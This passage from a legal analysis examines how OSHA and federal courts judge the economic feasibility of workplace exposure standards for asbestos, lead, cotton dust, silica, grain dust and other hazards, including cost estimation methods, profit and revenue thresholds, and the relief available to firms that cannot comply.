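OSHA gave every industry that used asbestos the same four years to comply. One expert thought that plants making asbestos cement or friction products, such as brake linings, could meet the lower limit almost immediately, while textile mills would need more than two years. OSHA justified the single date by "practical administration". Judge McGowan accepted this reason for giving all employers within an industry the same date, because he could not say that a separate date for each employer would be workable. He found it inadequate for giving different industries the same date, and sent that part of the standard back to OSHA.

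McGowan's distinction follows from the argument about equal burdens. If one of two competing textile mills has a later deadline, it has lower costs than the other in the meantime. A cement plant loses nothing if textile mills get more time, and its workers should not have to breathe more asbestos for years because the mills need that time. He recognised that a later deadline could also give one industry an advantage over another if the two compete.

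The lead standard gave secondary smelters, which recycle batteries and other scrap, five years to reach the final limit, half as long as it gave primary smelters. The secondary smelters' trade association complained that this would put them at a disadvantage. OSHA answered that the two groups competed only partly. Half of the secondary smelters' output was hard lead, while primary smelters produced almost entirely soft lead, and much of the secondary smelters' output belonged to battery makers and other companies that used it themselves. OSHA also expected the primary smelters, which set the market price, to raise it enough for the secondary smelters to recover much of their costs.

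The judges thought that the recyclers might still be at some disadvantage, and admitted that they might have disagreed with OSHA if they had weighed the evidence themselves. They upheld OSHA's finding because substantial evidence supported it. Uniform deadlines are therefore a good way to protect competition, but the law does not always require them. A rule that favours one segment is infeasible only if it threatens serious damage to the industry's structure, which is hard for the other segment to prove because courts defer to OSHA.

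### Industries with only a few firms

Calling a firm marginal assumes that its industry can lose it without much effect, which is doubtful when there are only three or four firms. McGowan touched on this problem in a footnote about an earlier case on car emissions. Three companies dominated American car making, and the court in that case thought each was so important to the economy that it could probably get the standard relaxed if it failed to comply. Its rivals would by then have prepared to fit emission controls, which made cars less efficient to run, so the company that had failed to comply could profit by selling cars without them. In McGowan's account, this justified making sure that all the major manufacturers could comply before the standard took effect.

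A small foundry that cannot comply may have to close while the standard stays in force, but if one of three car makers cannot comply, the government may have to delay or relax the standard for everyone. The foundry may have tried harder, but the car maker has more influence because its failure would do more damage. McGowan cited the emissions case only to illustrate the economic problems that such rules can cause, and did not make it part of the OSHA test. Still, his concern about concentration leads to a similar result, because an industry that goes from three firms to two loses much of its competition.

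Primary lead smelting had only four companies, and the D.C. Circuit did not say how many of them the industry could lose. It did suggest that an employer might later defend itself against enforcement by proving that its own collapse would wreck the industry's competitive structure, though probably only a large firm could prove this. In an industry that small, the surest way to show that the industry would survive was to show that every firm would, and OSHA had examined the finances of all four. It had concluded that each could remain profitable and competitive even if it had to absorb a large part of the cost, so the judges did not have to decide how many firms the industry could lose.

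## How OSHA shows that an industry can pay

The four primary smelters were a small part of the lead rulemaking. OSHA began by listing 46 industries in which workers might breathe lead, including shipbuilding, printing and car making. Together, these industries had about 70,000 workplaces. OSHA had to consider industries separately, because a limit that printers can easily afford may ruin smelters.

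According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall*, OSHA studied six industries in detail and relied on less evidence for the rest. OSHA expected simple controls to be enough in the many industries with little airborne lead. It estimated that these controls would cost $118.4 million for equipment ($188 per exposed worker) and $84.5 million a year ($134 per exposed worker), and said it had received no evidence that these industries could not pay. Smelting and battery making needed much more work.

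### From equipment prices to an annual cost

OSHA can start with an estimate from a consultant or the industry rather than collect all the data itself. It can correct that estimate as long as it identifies each error and assesses its size. For each of the main lead industries, a consultant produced a low, a high and a "best" estimate. For the low estimate, it took the lowest cost per worker and per ton at any plant it had studied and applied it to the whole industry. For the high estimate, it used the highest cost. For primary smelting, its best estimate was the sum of the figures for each plant. For the other industries it had only a sample of plants, so it used the geometric mean, which is less affected by one very expensive plant than an ordinary average.

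Many of OSHA's corrections were for double-counting, or including costs that the new standard would not cause. Some of the lead estimates included equipment that firms needed anyway under air pollution rules. Others included the cost of reaching the old limit of 200 micrograms, which some firms had never met. OSHA also wanted to subtract the benefits of new equipment, such as tax credits and higher output, from the cost. For cotton dust, it objected that the industry's estimate ignored the normal replacement of old machines. According to evidence before OSHA, new machines with dust controls cost less to run than old machines with dust controls, and their higher output could cover some or all of the cost of the controls.

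OSHA took the same approach to silica. *Costs of Compliance*, a chapter on the proposed silica rule, excludes the cost of controls that employers already had and of any they still needed to meet the existing limits. This is reasonable, because an employer should not escape a stricter limit by citing the cost of obeying a law it has been breaking. But the employer still has to pay for meeting both the old limit and the new one out of the same profits. In the lead rulemaking, OSHA said it had allowed for the older costs when it considered each industry's general finances. The older costs belong there, though outsiders will find such an allowance harder to check than a figure in a cost estimate.

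Equipment lasts for years, so OSHA converts its price into an annual cost before comparing it with a year's revenue and profit. For cotton dust, OSHA's contractor added together running costs, energy and an annual charge for the equipment. The charge covered depreciation, interest, overheads, property tax and insurance. To work out depreciation and interest, the contractor used a capital recovery factor, which gives the equal yearly payment that would pay off the equipment over its working life. If the equipment costs K and lasts n years, and the interest rate is r, the yearly payment is:

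K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Suppose a standard requires an industry to install $4 million of ventilation that lasts ten years. Spread over those ten years at 7% interest, the ventilation costs about $570,000 a year. If it also costs $230,000 a year to run, the standard's annual cost is about $800,000.

### The screening thresholds

OSHA generally considers a standard economically feasible for an industry if the annual cost is less than 1% of revenue or 10% of profit. It compared the silica rule's costs with these thresholds, as the D.C. Circuit described in *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017). OSHA called the benchmark "fairly modest" and said there was "no hard and fast rule". The percentages are OSHA's own rule of thumb. The Act contains none, and the D.C. Circuit set none when it upheld most of the lead standard.

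Suppose the industry that needs the ventilation has revenue of $100 million a year and profit of $5 million. The annual cost of $0.8 million is 0.8% of revenue, which is below the revenue threshold, but 16% of profit, which is above the profit threshold. The results differ because the industry's profit margin is only 5%. At a margin of 10%, the two thresholds are the same dollar amount, and an industry with a thinner margin reaches the profit threshold first.

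The share of revenue is roughly the price rise that would recover the cost if customers kept buying the same amount. The share of profit is the fraction of its profit the industry would lose if it could not raise prices. In the example, either customers pay 0.8% more or profit falls from $5 million to $4.2 million, and the percentages alone don't show which is more likely.

OSHA therefore looks more closely at an industry when costs exceed a threshold, including at whether the industry could survive the cost with its competitive structure intact, but does not treat the standard as infeasible for that reason alone. An industry-wide average can also hide serious trouble among smaller firms, so OSHA calculated the costs of the silica rule separately for small and very small employers.

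### Cost pass-through

Whether an industry can raise its prices depends largely on how customers respond. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity in the example is 0.5, a price rise of 0.8% reduces sales by about 0.4%, and the industry recovers nearly all of the cost. If the elasticity is 5, sales fall by about 4%, and the industry may do better to accept a lower profit.

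Companies can raise prices more easily when every domestic competitor has to comply, but imports and substitutes can still undercut them. Congress knew about this problem in 1970, when Representative Dent told the House that he was "very much disturbed" about adding to manufacturers' costs while they faced threats from abroad, but that he was more concerned about the people who did the work.

Foreign competition matters most when importers can supply much more at the current price. In the example, a domestic firm that raised its price by 0.8% would lose customers to imports, so the industry would have to absorb most of the $0.8 million. If foreign factories are already at full capacity, they cannot take many of those customers, so domestic firms can raise their prices. Tariffs and import quotas can have the same effect. When customers could switch to a substitute material, OSHA has to judge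 whether they choose mainly by price or prefer one material for other reasons. These judgments can matter more than the cost estimate, because an industry that can raise its prices can survive a much larger cost.

Even when prices rise enough to cover the annual cost, a firm has to raise the money for equipment before it can earn any of that money back. This is often harder for small firms, which may be unable to borrow as much. Congress responded by making small businesses eligible for government loans to comply with OSHA standards. When OSHA considers an industry's competitive structure, it therefore has to look at how firms of different sizes would finance compliance, as well as their yearly profits.

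### Cotton dust

OSHA estimated that the cotton dust standard would cost $656.5 million. The U.S. Supreme Court broke this down into $543 million for engineering controls in textile mills, $75 million for seed processing, $31.5 million for waste processing, and $7 million for monitoring, medical checks and similar requirements. The Research Triangle Institute (RTI), OSHA's contractor, had estimated $2.7 billion for the stricter standard that OSHA originally proposed, which set a limit of 200 micrograms in every process.

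Nearly half of RTI's total, about $1.26 billion, was for weaving and slashing. The final standard allowed 750 micrograms there, and RTI thought even a limit of 500 would cost those operations nothing. Another $292 million was for ginning (separating cotton fibre from the seed), which OSHA regulated separately. OSHA started from an RTI estimate of $1.1 billion for the engineering controls in textile mills.

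OSHA thought that $1.1 billion was still too high. RTI had included controls on machines that processed only synthetic fibres and made no cotton dust, and this could have raised its estimate by as much as 30%. It had also assumed that no mill had dust levels below the old limit, although 28% of the work areas at one large company, Burlington Industries, were already below 200 micrograms. OSHA therefore used the industry's lower estimate of $543 million, which drew on a survey of mills that processed 80% of the country's cotton. That estimate assumed looser limits for some operations, which was the mismatch Justice Stewart objected to.

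OSHA had more confidence in RTI's analysis of how the $2.7 billion would affect the industry. In yarn making, the annual cost came to 1.9 cents per dollar of sales, nearly double the revenue threshold that OSHA later used for silica. To keep their previous rate of return, yarn makers would have had to raise prices by 0.22 to 6.25 cents per dollar of sales, depending on the operation. If they could not raise prices at all, one of the six yarn-making operations would have lost money, and the other five would have earned returns of 1.4% to 3.9%, compared with a sector average of 4.1% before the standard.

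The manufacturers complained that RTI had simply assumed customers would pay. RTI did first assume that higher prices would not reduce sales, because it lacked the data to measure the effect on yarn. But it calculated that the assumption would not seriously distort its results unless a 1% price rise cut sales by substantially more than 1%. It then studied 25 cotton consumer products and found that, for 19 of them, a 1% price rise would reduce sales by 1% or less. Overall, it predicted that Americans would use 1.68% less cotton yarn.

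A cotton trade association objected that these were short-term responses, and that customers would have more time to switch to other products later. This is a sensible objection, since clothing makers need time to redesign their products. RTI's economist answered that his main method, which did not depend on the short-term figures, predicted an even smaller fall in sales.

The most obvious substitutes for cotton were synthetic fibres such as polyester. RTI found that competition between cotton and synthetics had probably depended mostly on factors other than price, such as advertising, new fabrics and ease of care. A vice-president of Chase Manhattan Bank who specialised in textiles testified that polyester had already taken most of the markets it could, and that consumers still preferred cotton for some products, including towels. OSHA added that synthetics are made from petroleum, so changes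 in the oil price might also affect the competition. This evidence suggests that a small rise in the price of cotton would not drive many customers away, but it is weaker for the operations that needed a rise of more than 6%.

RTI concluded that international agreements restricting textile imports had "tended to smother" the effects of small differences between domestic and foreign prices. This finding was reasonable while the restrictions lasted, but it depended on trade policy, which OSHA does not control. Without the agreements, the same price rise would have been riskier for the mills.

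RTI also compared the cost of the equipment with firms' after-tax profits. In four of the six yarn-making operations, the equipment would cost less than twice the profit. In the other two, it would cost between two and six times the profit. RTI expected those two operations to have trouble raising the money, especially at smaller companies, but concluded that nothing in its study showed a serious threat to the industry as a whole.

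RTI's $2.7 billion was more than four times OSHA's estimate, a margin that reassured the Supreme Court. That margin is persuasive for the industry as a whole but misleading for yarn makers. RTI had assumed a cost of $984 million for yarn making, while OSHA's estimate included $543 million for engineering controls in all textile mills, so RTI's figure for yarn making may have been as little as 1.8 times OSHA's. That is still a large allowance for error, but the smaller margin matters because yarn making had the strictest limit.

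### Lead smelting

The primary lead smelters had to reach an interim limit of 100 micrograms within three years and the final limit of 50 within ten. OSHA estimated that the equipment for the interim limit would cost $32 million to $47.2 million in 1976 dollars. It had reduced the consultants' and industry's figures partly because they included about 30% for meeting air pollution rules. The annual cost was 0.4 to 0.6 cents per pound of lead, and OSHA concluded that the smelters could raise their price by as much as a cent.

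This conclusion depended on OSHA's finding that battery makers, which bought almost half of the lead produced in the United States, changed their purchases little when the price changed. One of OSHA's consultants was more pessimistic, but had assumed that the smelters would have to absorb the whole cost. Eula Bingham, the head of OSHA, expressed the agency's view more bluntly in a speech to steelworkers, saying that she could not understand a society unwilling to pay a dollar more for a battery to protect the workers who made it. The court thought the speech unwise because it made her look biased, but did not overturn the standard over it.

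American smelters could charge more without losing many sales to foreign producers if those producers could not easily sell more lead in the United States and had growing markets elsewhere. OSHA found that foreign supply, like the demand for lead, responded little to price, and that growing car use and industrialisation abroad would increase demand. OSHA also inferred that ASARCO, one of the four companies, expected to recover the cost of its environmental controls, because it had recently committed nearly $90 million to them at two smelters while claiming to be in financial danger. The controls added 6.2 cents a pound to its costs, almost a third of the price of lead at the time.

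OSHA also considered what would happen if prices did not rise. According to evidence from the steelworkers' union, the smelters would then lose about 2% of the industry's 1976 after-tax profits. For individual companies, the loss ranged from 1.7% to 15.9%. At least one company would therefore have exceeded the 10% threshold that OSHA later used for silica, though the industry as a whole was far below it.

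The estimates covered only the interim limit. OSHA did not calculate the extra cost of reaching 50 micrograms, because it did not know which technology the smelters would develop. It reasoned that they could raise the price by a cent and needed only 0.4 to 0.6 cents of that for the interim limit, so they could use the rest for the final one. The court accepted this reasoning, but it is the weakest part of the finding, because OSHA could not know that the remaining 0.4 to 0.6 cents would be enough without some idea of the cost. The ten-year deadline makes it more defensible, since the companies had time to develop cheaper methods and any figure for equipment that did not yet exist would have been largely a guess.

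The secondary smelters had less control over their prices, because there were many of them and new firms could enter the business cheaply. OSHA calculated an upper limit for their costs by assuming they would all rebuild their plants to use a cleaner Danish process. This would cost $90.6 million, or about 1.3 cents a pound each year after tax. If the primary smelters raised the price by one cent, the secondary smelters would still have to cover the other 0.3 cents. OSHA expected higher productivity and a tax credit for recycling equipment to help cover it.

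### Silica

The 2016 silica rule lowered the limit to 50 micrograms for all the industries it covered, from 100 in most industries and 250 in construction. When employers challenged the rule, they disputed the evidence for foundries, construction and hydraulic fracturing (pumping fluid and sand underground to release oil and gas), but not OSHA's general method for judging economic feasibility.

OSHA's figures for all three were below both thresholds. Costs were at most 5.62% of profit for any group of foundries and 3.66% for any group of construction firms. For hydraulic fracturing, they were 0.56% of revenue and 7.94% of profit. If the true costs had been twice OSHA's estimate for foundries, or three times its estimate for construction, they would only just have exceeded the profit threshold.

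The employers pointed out that costs for small and very small fracturing firms, and for very small foundries, exceeded OSHA's thresholds. The D.C. Circuit answered that this only required OSHA to investigate further, which it had done, and that a standard can pass the test even if some marginal firms are lost. A small firm therefore cannot defeat a standard just by showing that its costs are above the thresholds.

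Foundries objected to how OSHA had excluded the cost of meeting the old limit from its estimate for the new one. Where workers breathed more silica than the old limit allowed, OSHA split the cost of reducing their exposure equally between the two limits. It reasoned that these exposures averaged about 300 micrograms, that most of the expense went to installing the ventilation needed to reach the old limit of 100, and that going from there to the new limit of 50 was a smaller step. The foundries replied that each further reduction costs more than the last, which is often true of pollution controls. The court found OSHA's assumption reasonable and added that any error would be harmless because the estimated costs were so far below the thresholds. Even if OSHA had attributed the entire cost to the new limit, the cost for the worst-placed group of foundries could not have exceeded about 11% of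 profit.

OSHA had also calculated costs per exposed worker, while a study that the industry cited calculated them per plant. The choice matters most for small plants, because one ventilation system may cost nearly the same whether it protects two workers or twenty. The court acknowledged that OSHA's method could underestimate costs for such plants, but the industry's method could overestimate them when only some workers were exposed or a plant already had some controls. The court let OSHA choose between the methods. It also let OSHA price the cheapest combination of controls with which a typical foundry could comply, even though OSHA had described more expensive controls as technologically feasible.

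The employers argued that OSHA's revenue and profit figures for hydraulic fracturing did not reflect the fall in oil prices. OSHA acknowledged that the fall had caused bankruptcies across the oil industry, but it cited a forecast that prices would recover. It also said that the rule would cost the industry only a small fraction of what it gained or lost from ordinary changes in energy prices. This is good evidence that the industry's survival did not depend on the rule, and the employers never claimed that it did, although even a small cost can bankrupt a company that is already struggling. The court also noted that the industry had five years to comply.

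Construction firms said some of OSHA's cost estimates were implausibly low, at under $1,000 a year for each affected business. OSHA explained that many of these businesses had only a few exposed workers and that the controls were often inexpensive attachments to hand tools. The court accepted the explanation. Construction firms also have less to fear from imports than foundries do, because they must do most of their work at the building site, where American rules apply.

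Small firms in other industries also faced high costs. According to *Regulation Review*, an analysis by the think tank American Action Forum, about 99% of the more than 650,000 businesses and other organisations affected by the rule were small. OSHA uses a stricter threshold of 5% of profits to judge whether a rule significantly affects small businesses, and American Action Forum counted 15 industries in which the cost to small organisations exceeded it. That cost exceeded 1% of revenue in only one industry, so small firms in nearly all of the 15 could recover it by raising prices by 1% or less, if their customers did not switch to imports or other materials. The employers disputed the economic evidence for only three industries, so the court did not have to decide whether OSHA had shown that small firms in the others could raise their prices.

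## Standards that courts sent back as not shown to be affordable

The employers who challenged the silica rule lost partly because OSHA's estimates left such a wide margin for error. Other employers have won. In the leading cases they won because OSHA had not shown that the industry would survive, not because a court found that the standard would ruin it, and the courts told OSHA to reconsider. OSHA itself made the only outright finding that a limit was unaffordable, which concerned small metal foundries.

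### The lead industries that OSHA had to study again

In the 1980 lead decision, the D.C. Circuit upheld the limit of 50 micrograms for smelters and battery makers but sent back OSHA's findings for 38 other industries. OSHA had dealt with most of them as a group, and the judges wanted evidence for each one. In the meantime, employers in these industries still had to reach 50 micrograms but could rely partly on respirators.

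The work took about ten years, and the D.C. Circuit (1991) reviewed the last of it in *American Iron and Steel Institute v. OSHA*. By the end of 1981 OSHA had found the limit feasible for all but nine of the industries, and in 1989 it found the same for eight of those. The exception was non-ferrous foundries, which cast brass, bronze and other metals not based on iron. Large foundries could pay for the controls out of profits. But for many foundries with fewer than twenty workers, the cost would exceed profits, and customers would not pay more. OSHA predicted that 42% to 57% of the small foundries would close. Small foundries made up 60% of the industry's firms, so OSHA concluded that the limit was infeasible for the industry as a whole.

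OSHA then looked for a limit that small foundries could afford. In inspection records, most exposures at these foundries were either below 100 micrograms, and usually below 75, or above 200. Some foundries had controlled their dust and others had hardly tried, so a limit of 75 would cost little more than a limit of 150. OSHA set 75 for small foundries and kept 50 for large ones. It estimated that 259 of the 736 small foundries would have to pay for controls and that about 138 would close, but those had only 4% of the industry's capacity. The court thought OSHA was clearly right that losing them would not harm the industry's competitive structure.

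OSHA had emphasised the number of firms when it rejected 50 micrograms for small foundries, and their capacity when it accepted 75. If the foundries that would have closed at 50 were about as large as the 138, they had only about 9% to 12% of capacity. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit had accepted that as many as 200 small battery makers might close, because at least thirty larger firms with 90% of the market would remain. OSHA might therefore have been able to defend 50 micrograms for every foundry. The court did not consider this, because OSHA had already rejected that limit for small foundries and the foundries wanted a looser one.

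The brass and bronze ingot makers, which melt scrap into raw material for the foundries, won their case. OSHA estimated that the limit would cost the sixteen producers $2.9 million a year in total. They could not easily raise prices, because some customers could process scrap themselves. The industry submitted accounts showing that eleven of the producers had together lost money from 1983 to 1985 and made a nominal profit in 1986. OSHA gave these figures little weight because they left out five firms and did not distinguish weak firms from strong ones.

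OSHA instead used the average profit margin of sixty firms in a broader category of metal businesses. This implied that the ingot makers earned $5.7 million a year and would lose about 34% of it. But at most sixteen of the sixty firms made ingots, so OSHA had replaced the ingot industry's incomplete figures with figures mostly from other industries. Its own contractor had accepted the industry's accounts and called the loss of profit "impossible to sustain over the long run". The court set aside the finding, in part because OSHA had used figures that appeared only after the comment period ended. It told OSHA to reconsider quickly and let the ingot makers keep using respirators in the meantime.

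In the same opinion, the court upheld the limit for the five remaining secondary copper smelters, which recycle scrap, although OSHA expected them to lose 25% of their profits and pass none of the cost on to customers. Both that loss and the 34% loss are far above the 10% at which OSHA looks more closely, but neither was too large in itself. The main difference was that the copper smelters' trade association failed to discredit OSHA's evidence.

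Courts also do not send a standard back merely because the industry is in decline. About 250 independent companies broke up used batteries for their lead in 1978, and by the late 1980s only two or three were left. Their trade association blamed the old limit of 200 micrograms and said that a stricter one would put the remaining companies out of business. OSHA answered that the old limit dated from 1971, while the decline began after 1978 and was caused by new hazardous waste rules and a fall in the price of scrap lead from 27 cents a pound to 6. The court accepted this explanation. It added that even a small cost could ruin a weak industry, but that nobody had shown it would ruin this one.

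### Grain elevators and the speed of a broom

Explosions in American grain facilities killed 59 people over eight days in December 1977. Ten years later OSHA issued a standard for the industry that required the operators of grain elevators, the buildings where grain is stored and loaded, to start cleaning whenever dust near the most likely sources of ignition was an eighth of an inch deep. Section 6(b)(5) did not apply because explosions are ordinary accidents, but Judge Smith (1989), in *National Grain and Feed Association v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, still applied the lead decision's test of economic feasibility.

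The largest cost was labour, so the estimate depended on how fast a worker can clean a floor. OSHA assumed 8,100 square feet an hour, based on one study of vacuuming in a factory and another of sweeping carpets. The industry said 1,500 at most, citing three studies that drew on visits to working grain facilities. OSHA had commissioned two of those studies.

The difference could determine whether the large elevators that load grain for export could afford the standard. OSHA estimated that it would take 7.1% of their net income if they cleaned once a shift and 21.1% if they cleaned three times, which implies that nearly all the cost was cleaning. At a cleaning rate of 1,500 square feet an hour, cleaning once would take about 38% of their income, and cleaning three times would take more than all of it.

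Smith found the industry's evidence better than OSHA's, which took no account of the practical difficulties of cleaning a real elevator, but he did not decide which rate was right. He sent the question of economic feasibility back to OSHA and suspended the eighth-of-an-inch rule until the agency had answered it, but left the rest of the standard in force. He also told OSHA to consider extending the rule to the whole elevator, as the unions wanted, so the employers' victory could have led to a stricter rule. Dust in the rest of the elevator matters because most deaths occur when a first explosion shakes loose dust elsewhere in the building and that dust explodes too.

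OSHA had also predicted that the standard would make at most 183 elevators unprofitable, less than 1% of the total. It excluded the 16% of country elevators (the smaller ones that serve local farmers) that were already losing money, reasoning that the standard would not be the cause if they failed. The industry did not challenge this reasoning, but it is doubtful, because a firm that loses money one year may recover the next, and a new cost can prevent that recovery. One of the surviving battery breakers, for example, had a return on equity of minus 24% in 1986 and plus 56% in 1987.

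### Dry cleaners among the barbers

By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances under its full procedure, and it calculated that reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades at that rate. So in 1989 it issued limits for 428 substances at once. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck them all down in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992). Judge Fay found that OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk or that the limits were feasible.

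OSHA had relied on the government's system of industry codes, in which more digits mean a narrower category. Code 28 covers chemicals and related products, while code 2812 covers only alkalies and chlorine. OSHA mostly used the two-digit codes. It conceded that its economic conclusions were most reliable for these broad sectors, but argued that costs were low enough for every part of each sector to afford.

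OSHA assessed the new limit on perchloroethylene, a solvent used in dry cleaning, against too broad a sector. It compared the cost with the sales and profits of "personal services", which also includes barbers, funeral homes, shoe repairers and photography studios, although only the dry cleaners had to pay. If, for example, the sector made $1 billion a year in profit, dry cleaners made $100 million of that, and the limit cost $30 million, the cost would be 3% of the sector's profit but 30% of the dry cleaners'. The employers claimed that the effect on dry cleaning was more than ten times OSHA's estimate. OSHA had also not examined industrial degreasers, the other main users of the solvent.

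The mistake could hurt workers as well as employers. OSHA had set the limit at 25 parts per million and said the evidence did not show that a lower limit was feasible, though it admitted that the remaining cancer risk was significant. The unions thought 10 might be possible, while the industry said even 25 was not. Fay could not tell from the evidence who was right. He also rejected the four years OSHA had given every industry to install controls, because OSHA itself said the necessary technology was mostly available already.

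OSHA estimated that the 428 limits would have prevented 683 deaths a year. The ruling returned 212 of the substances to their older, looser federal limits and left another 164 with no federal limit of their own. OSHA had tried to avoid the slow work of proving feasibility industry by industry for hundreds of chemicals, and the attempt failed.

### Cadmium pigments

Two years later the same court found a similar fault on a much smaller scale. Cadmium pigments colour plastics and ceramics red and yellow. Businesses called dry colour formulators buy the pigments as powder, blend them to order and usually seal them into pellets. Their workers breathe the dust while mixing. In 1992 OSHA set a limit of 5 micrograms for all cadmium compounds. It let some other users of cadmium rely partly on respirators, as it later did for aircraft painters exposed to chromium, but it did not let the formulators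 do so.

In *Color Pigments Mfrs. Ass'n, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Admin*, Judge Birch (1994) accepted that the pigments were dangerous enough to regulate but rejected OSHA's finding that formulators could meet the limit and afford it. According to a case summary by ELR (1994), a publisher of environmental law reports, OSHA had grouped the formulators with other pigment users and had not studied any of them. The pigment manufacturers' association brought the case, saying its customers were too small and disorganised to do so themselves. Birch told OSHA to study the formulators and decide whether they needed the same allowance as the other users.

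OSHA (1999) told a lawyer for Iowa's labour commissioner in a letter that in September 1994 it had instructed its inspectors not to enforce the new limit at formulators anywhere in the country and to apply the old cadmium limits instead. Five years later it still had not done the study, because it had put its resources into other priorities. So the formulators escaped the limit for years without anyone showing that they could not afford it. The D.C. Circuit had avoided this result in the case on the lead standard by requiring respirators while OSHA did its research.

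### Where an industry begins and ends

OSHA's broad categories could have hidden the ruin of the dry cleaners or the formulators, but very narrow categories would protect marginal firms from standards that might close them. If "foundries with old furnaces and no ventilation" were an industry, nearly every member would be marginal, and any limit that closed them would destroy the industry. Employers would then have the firm-by-firm test that Judge McGowan rejected in the asbestos case.

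None of these courts defined an industry. Fay came closest to a rule when he said that OSHA may not group large categories of industries together without explaining why its findings for the group fit each of them. That still lets OSHA decide where one industry ends and another begins. The D.C. Circuit later even let OSHA separate the foundries from the ingot makers, which had counted as a single industry in 1980. If they had stayed together, the troubles of sixteen ingot makers would hardly have shown up beside more than a thousand foundries.

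Steelmakers were losing money on the steel they made with added lead, and their trade association tried to defeat the lead limit by arguing that OSHA should compare its cost with the results of leaded steel alone. The court agreed with OSHA that leaded steel was not a "stand alone" sector, because no mill made it continuously and the companies were investing in it and signing long-term contracts despite the losses. OSHA could therefore count the profits of the whole steel business.

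That appears to conflict with a footnote on copper smelting in the same D.C. Circuit opinion. OSHA had pointed out that one closed smelter belonged to a conglomerate, which might have preferred to invest elsewhere. The court replied that ownership cannot matter, because a conglomerate is as likely as an independent owner to close a plant that earns too little. Different judges wrote the two passages, which may explain the difference. The passages are still consistent if the question is whether the owner would keep the operation going, not just whether it has the money. The steel companies' contracts and investments were good evidence that they would keep operating.

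No court has stated the principle, but the results suggest that a group of firms should count as an industry if it does distinct work, with its own costs and customers, and has to pay for controls out of what that work earns. Dry cleaners, formulators and ingot makers fit. Leaded steel does not, because the same companies make it in the same mills as their other steel. Small foundries do not fit either, since they do much the same work as large ones, so their closure matters only for its effect on the whole foundry industry. OSHA may still give them a looser limit, as it did. Neglecting its ventilation would not make a firm a separate industry under this principle.

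Even so, the principle does not explain all of OSHA's categories. OSHA treated the independent battery breakers as an industry, although they did the same work as the battery-breaking departments of lead smelters and differed mainly in who owned them. By the time OSHA assessed what they could afford, it was studying two companies, Ace and Ashland. It estimated that the limit would cost at most 16% of Ace's profits and 22% of Ashland's, so the court did not have to decide whether the industry could survive if one of them failed.

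## What a single firm that cannot comply may do

A standard can be feasible for an industry even if some firms cannot meet it. In its 1980 decision on lead, the D.C. Circuit held that once OSHA has shown general feasibility, the law presumes that firms in the industry can reach the limit through engineering controls and work practices. A firm that disputes this must prove otherwise. If it succeeds, it can usually rely on respirators, for a time or for particular jobs, while still protecting its workers to the same limit.

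The judges took this later relief into account when they decided how much OSHA had to prove at the start. OSHA could rely on evidence about the typical firm because a firm with unusual problems would get another hearing. Earlier courts had reasoned the same way without looking closely at the relief the Act provides, some of which is of little use to a firm in trouble.

### Variances and deadlines

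An employer can apply to OSHA for a variance, which is permission to depart from a standard. OSHA grants a permanent variance only if the workplace will be "as safe and healthful" as the standard would make it. For example, an employer might seek one to use a different machine guard that works as well as the required one. A permanent variance does not help a firm that cannot reach the required level of safety by any method. The D.C. Circuit noted that such a firm could qualify only if OSHA treated respirators as equal to engineering controls, but OSHA ranks respirators last. Permanent variances also have little relevance to exposure limits, which already leave the choice of equipment largely to the employer.

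A temporary variance gives an employer more time if it can show that it cannot comply by the effective date because it cannot get the necessary staff, materials or equipment, or cannot finish building work in time. The variance lasts up to a year, and the court read the Act as allowing two renewals, for a total of three years, though the lead industry's trade association thought the maximum was two years. OSHA did not count economic hardship as a reason. On that view, a foundry may qualify if its ventilation fans arrive a year late, but not if it cannot borrow the money to buy them.

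Long deadlines in the standard itself are more generous, and no firm has to apply for them. The lead standard gave industries between one and ten years to reach the final limit without respirators, and required employers to file written plans for doing so. OSHA also agreed not to cite a firm for missing the interim limit if the firm planned to go directly to the final limit and meeting the interim one first would waste money. OSHA has to justify these deadlines when it issues the standard, so a firm can take the full period without proving that it needs it.

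### A duty to do only what is feasible

Most of OSHA's health standards require engineering controls only where they are feasible. The cotton dust standard, for instance, let a mill use respirators to the extent it could show that engineering controls were not feasible. The D.C. Circuit asked, "How can such a standard ever be infeasible?" If employers have to do only what is feasible, OSHA could set any limit and defend it by saying that no employer had to do the impossible.

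The court resolved this difficulty with a presumption of feasibility. Before anyone enforces a limit, OSHA must have produced substantial evidence that the industry can feasibly meet it. An employer who claims that it cannot comply then has to prove it. Suppose the limit is 50 micrograms and a plant has got down to 70. Even if the plant proves that it can go no lower, it must keep the ventilation that gets it to 70 and use respirators to make up the difference. The feasibility requirement still limits OSHA, because without the evidence about the industry, the employer would not have to prove anything.

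Judge MacKinnon, who dissented, thought putting this burden on employers conflicted with the Supreme Court's benzene decision, which made OSHA prove its case. The majority answered that that decision concerned proof of significant risk, and that OSHA still had to prove feasibility for the industry first.

The lead standard caused more difficulty because OSHA had left the word "feasible" out of its rule on engineering controls. A firm that did not meet the limit without counting respirators was in violation. The trade association argued that a rule with no exceptions had to be feasible in every workplace, and that OSHA had conceded this one was not, because the agency expected some maintenance work in smelters to exceed the limit. OSHA explained the omission inconsistently, saying at one point that it had dropped the word to stop individual employers from pleading infeasibility, and at another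 that they could still do so in special cases. Its lawyer told the judges that OSHA would never enforce an impossible standard. The judges accepted the reading that let employers plead infeasibility in special cases, though they admitted that the association's reading had some basis in the text.

OSHA removed the doubt in 1981, when *Occupational Exposure to Lead; Revised Supplemental Statement of Reasons* made feasibility part of the rule again. The agency said it did not expect employers to guarantee that engineering controls would reach the limit, and employers could use respirators once they had demonstrated that other controls were infeasible. The burden of proof stayed on employers, where the court had put it.

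The same amendment gave some employers relief without requiring them to prove infeasibility. If no worker is exposed above the limit on more than 30 days a year, the employer may use any combination of controls, including respirators and rotating workers between jobs, but must still meet the old limit of 200 micrograms through engineering controls. OSHA reasoned that people will put up with a respirator for a few weeks. It also calculated that if workers breathed no more than 50 micrograms on those days, their average blood lead would probably stay below 30 micrograms per 100 millilitres, the lowest level at which it had found possible harm. Under the same amendment, the industries that OSHA had been told to study again got two and a half years to install controls. Such an exemption is easier to use than a defence in court, but OSHA has to foresee the problem and find that many firms share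 it.

### Fighting a citation

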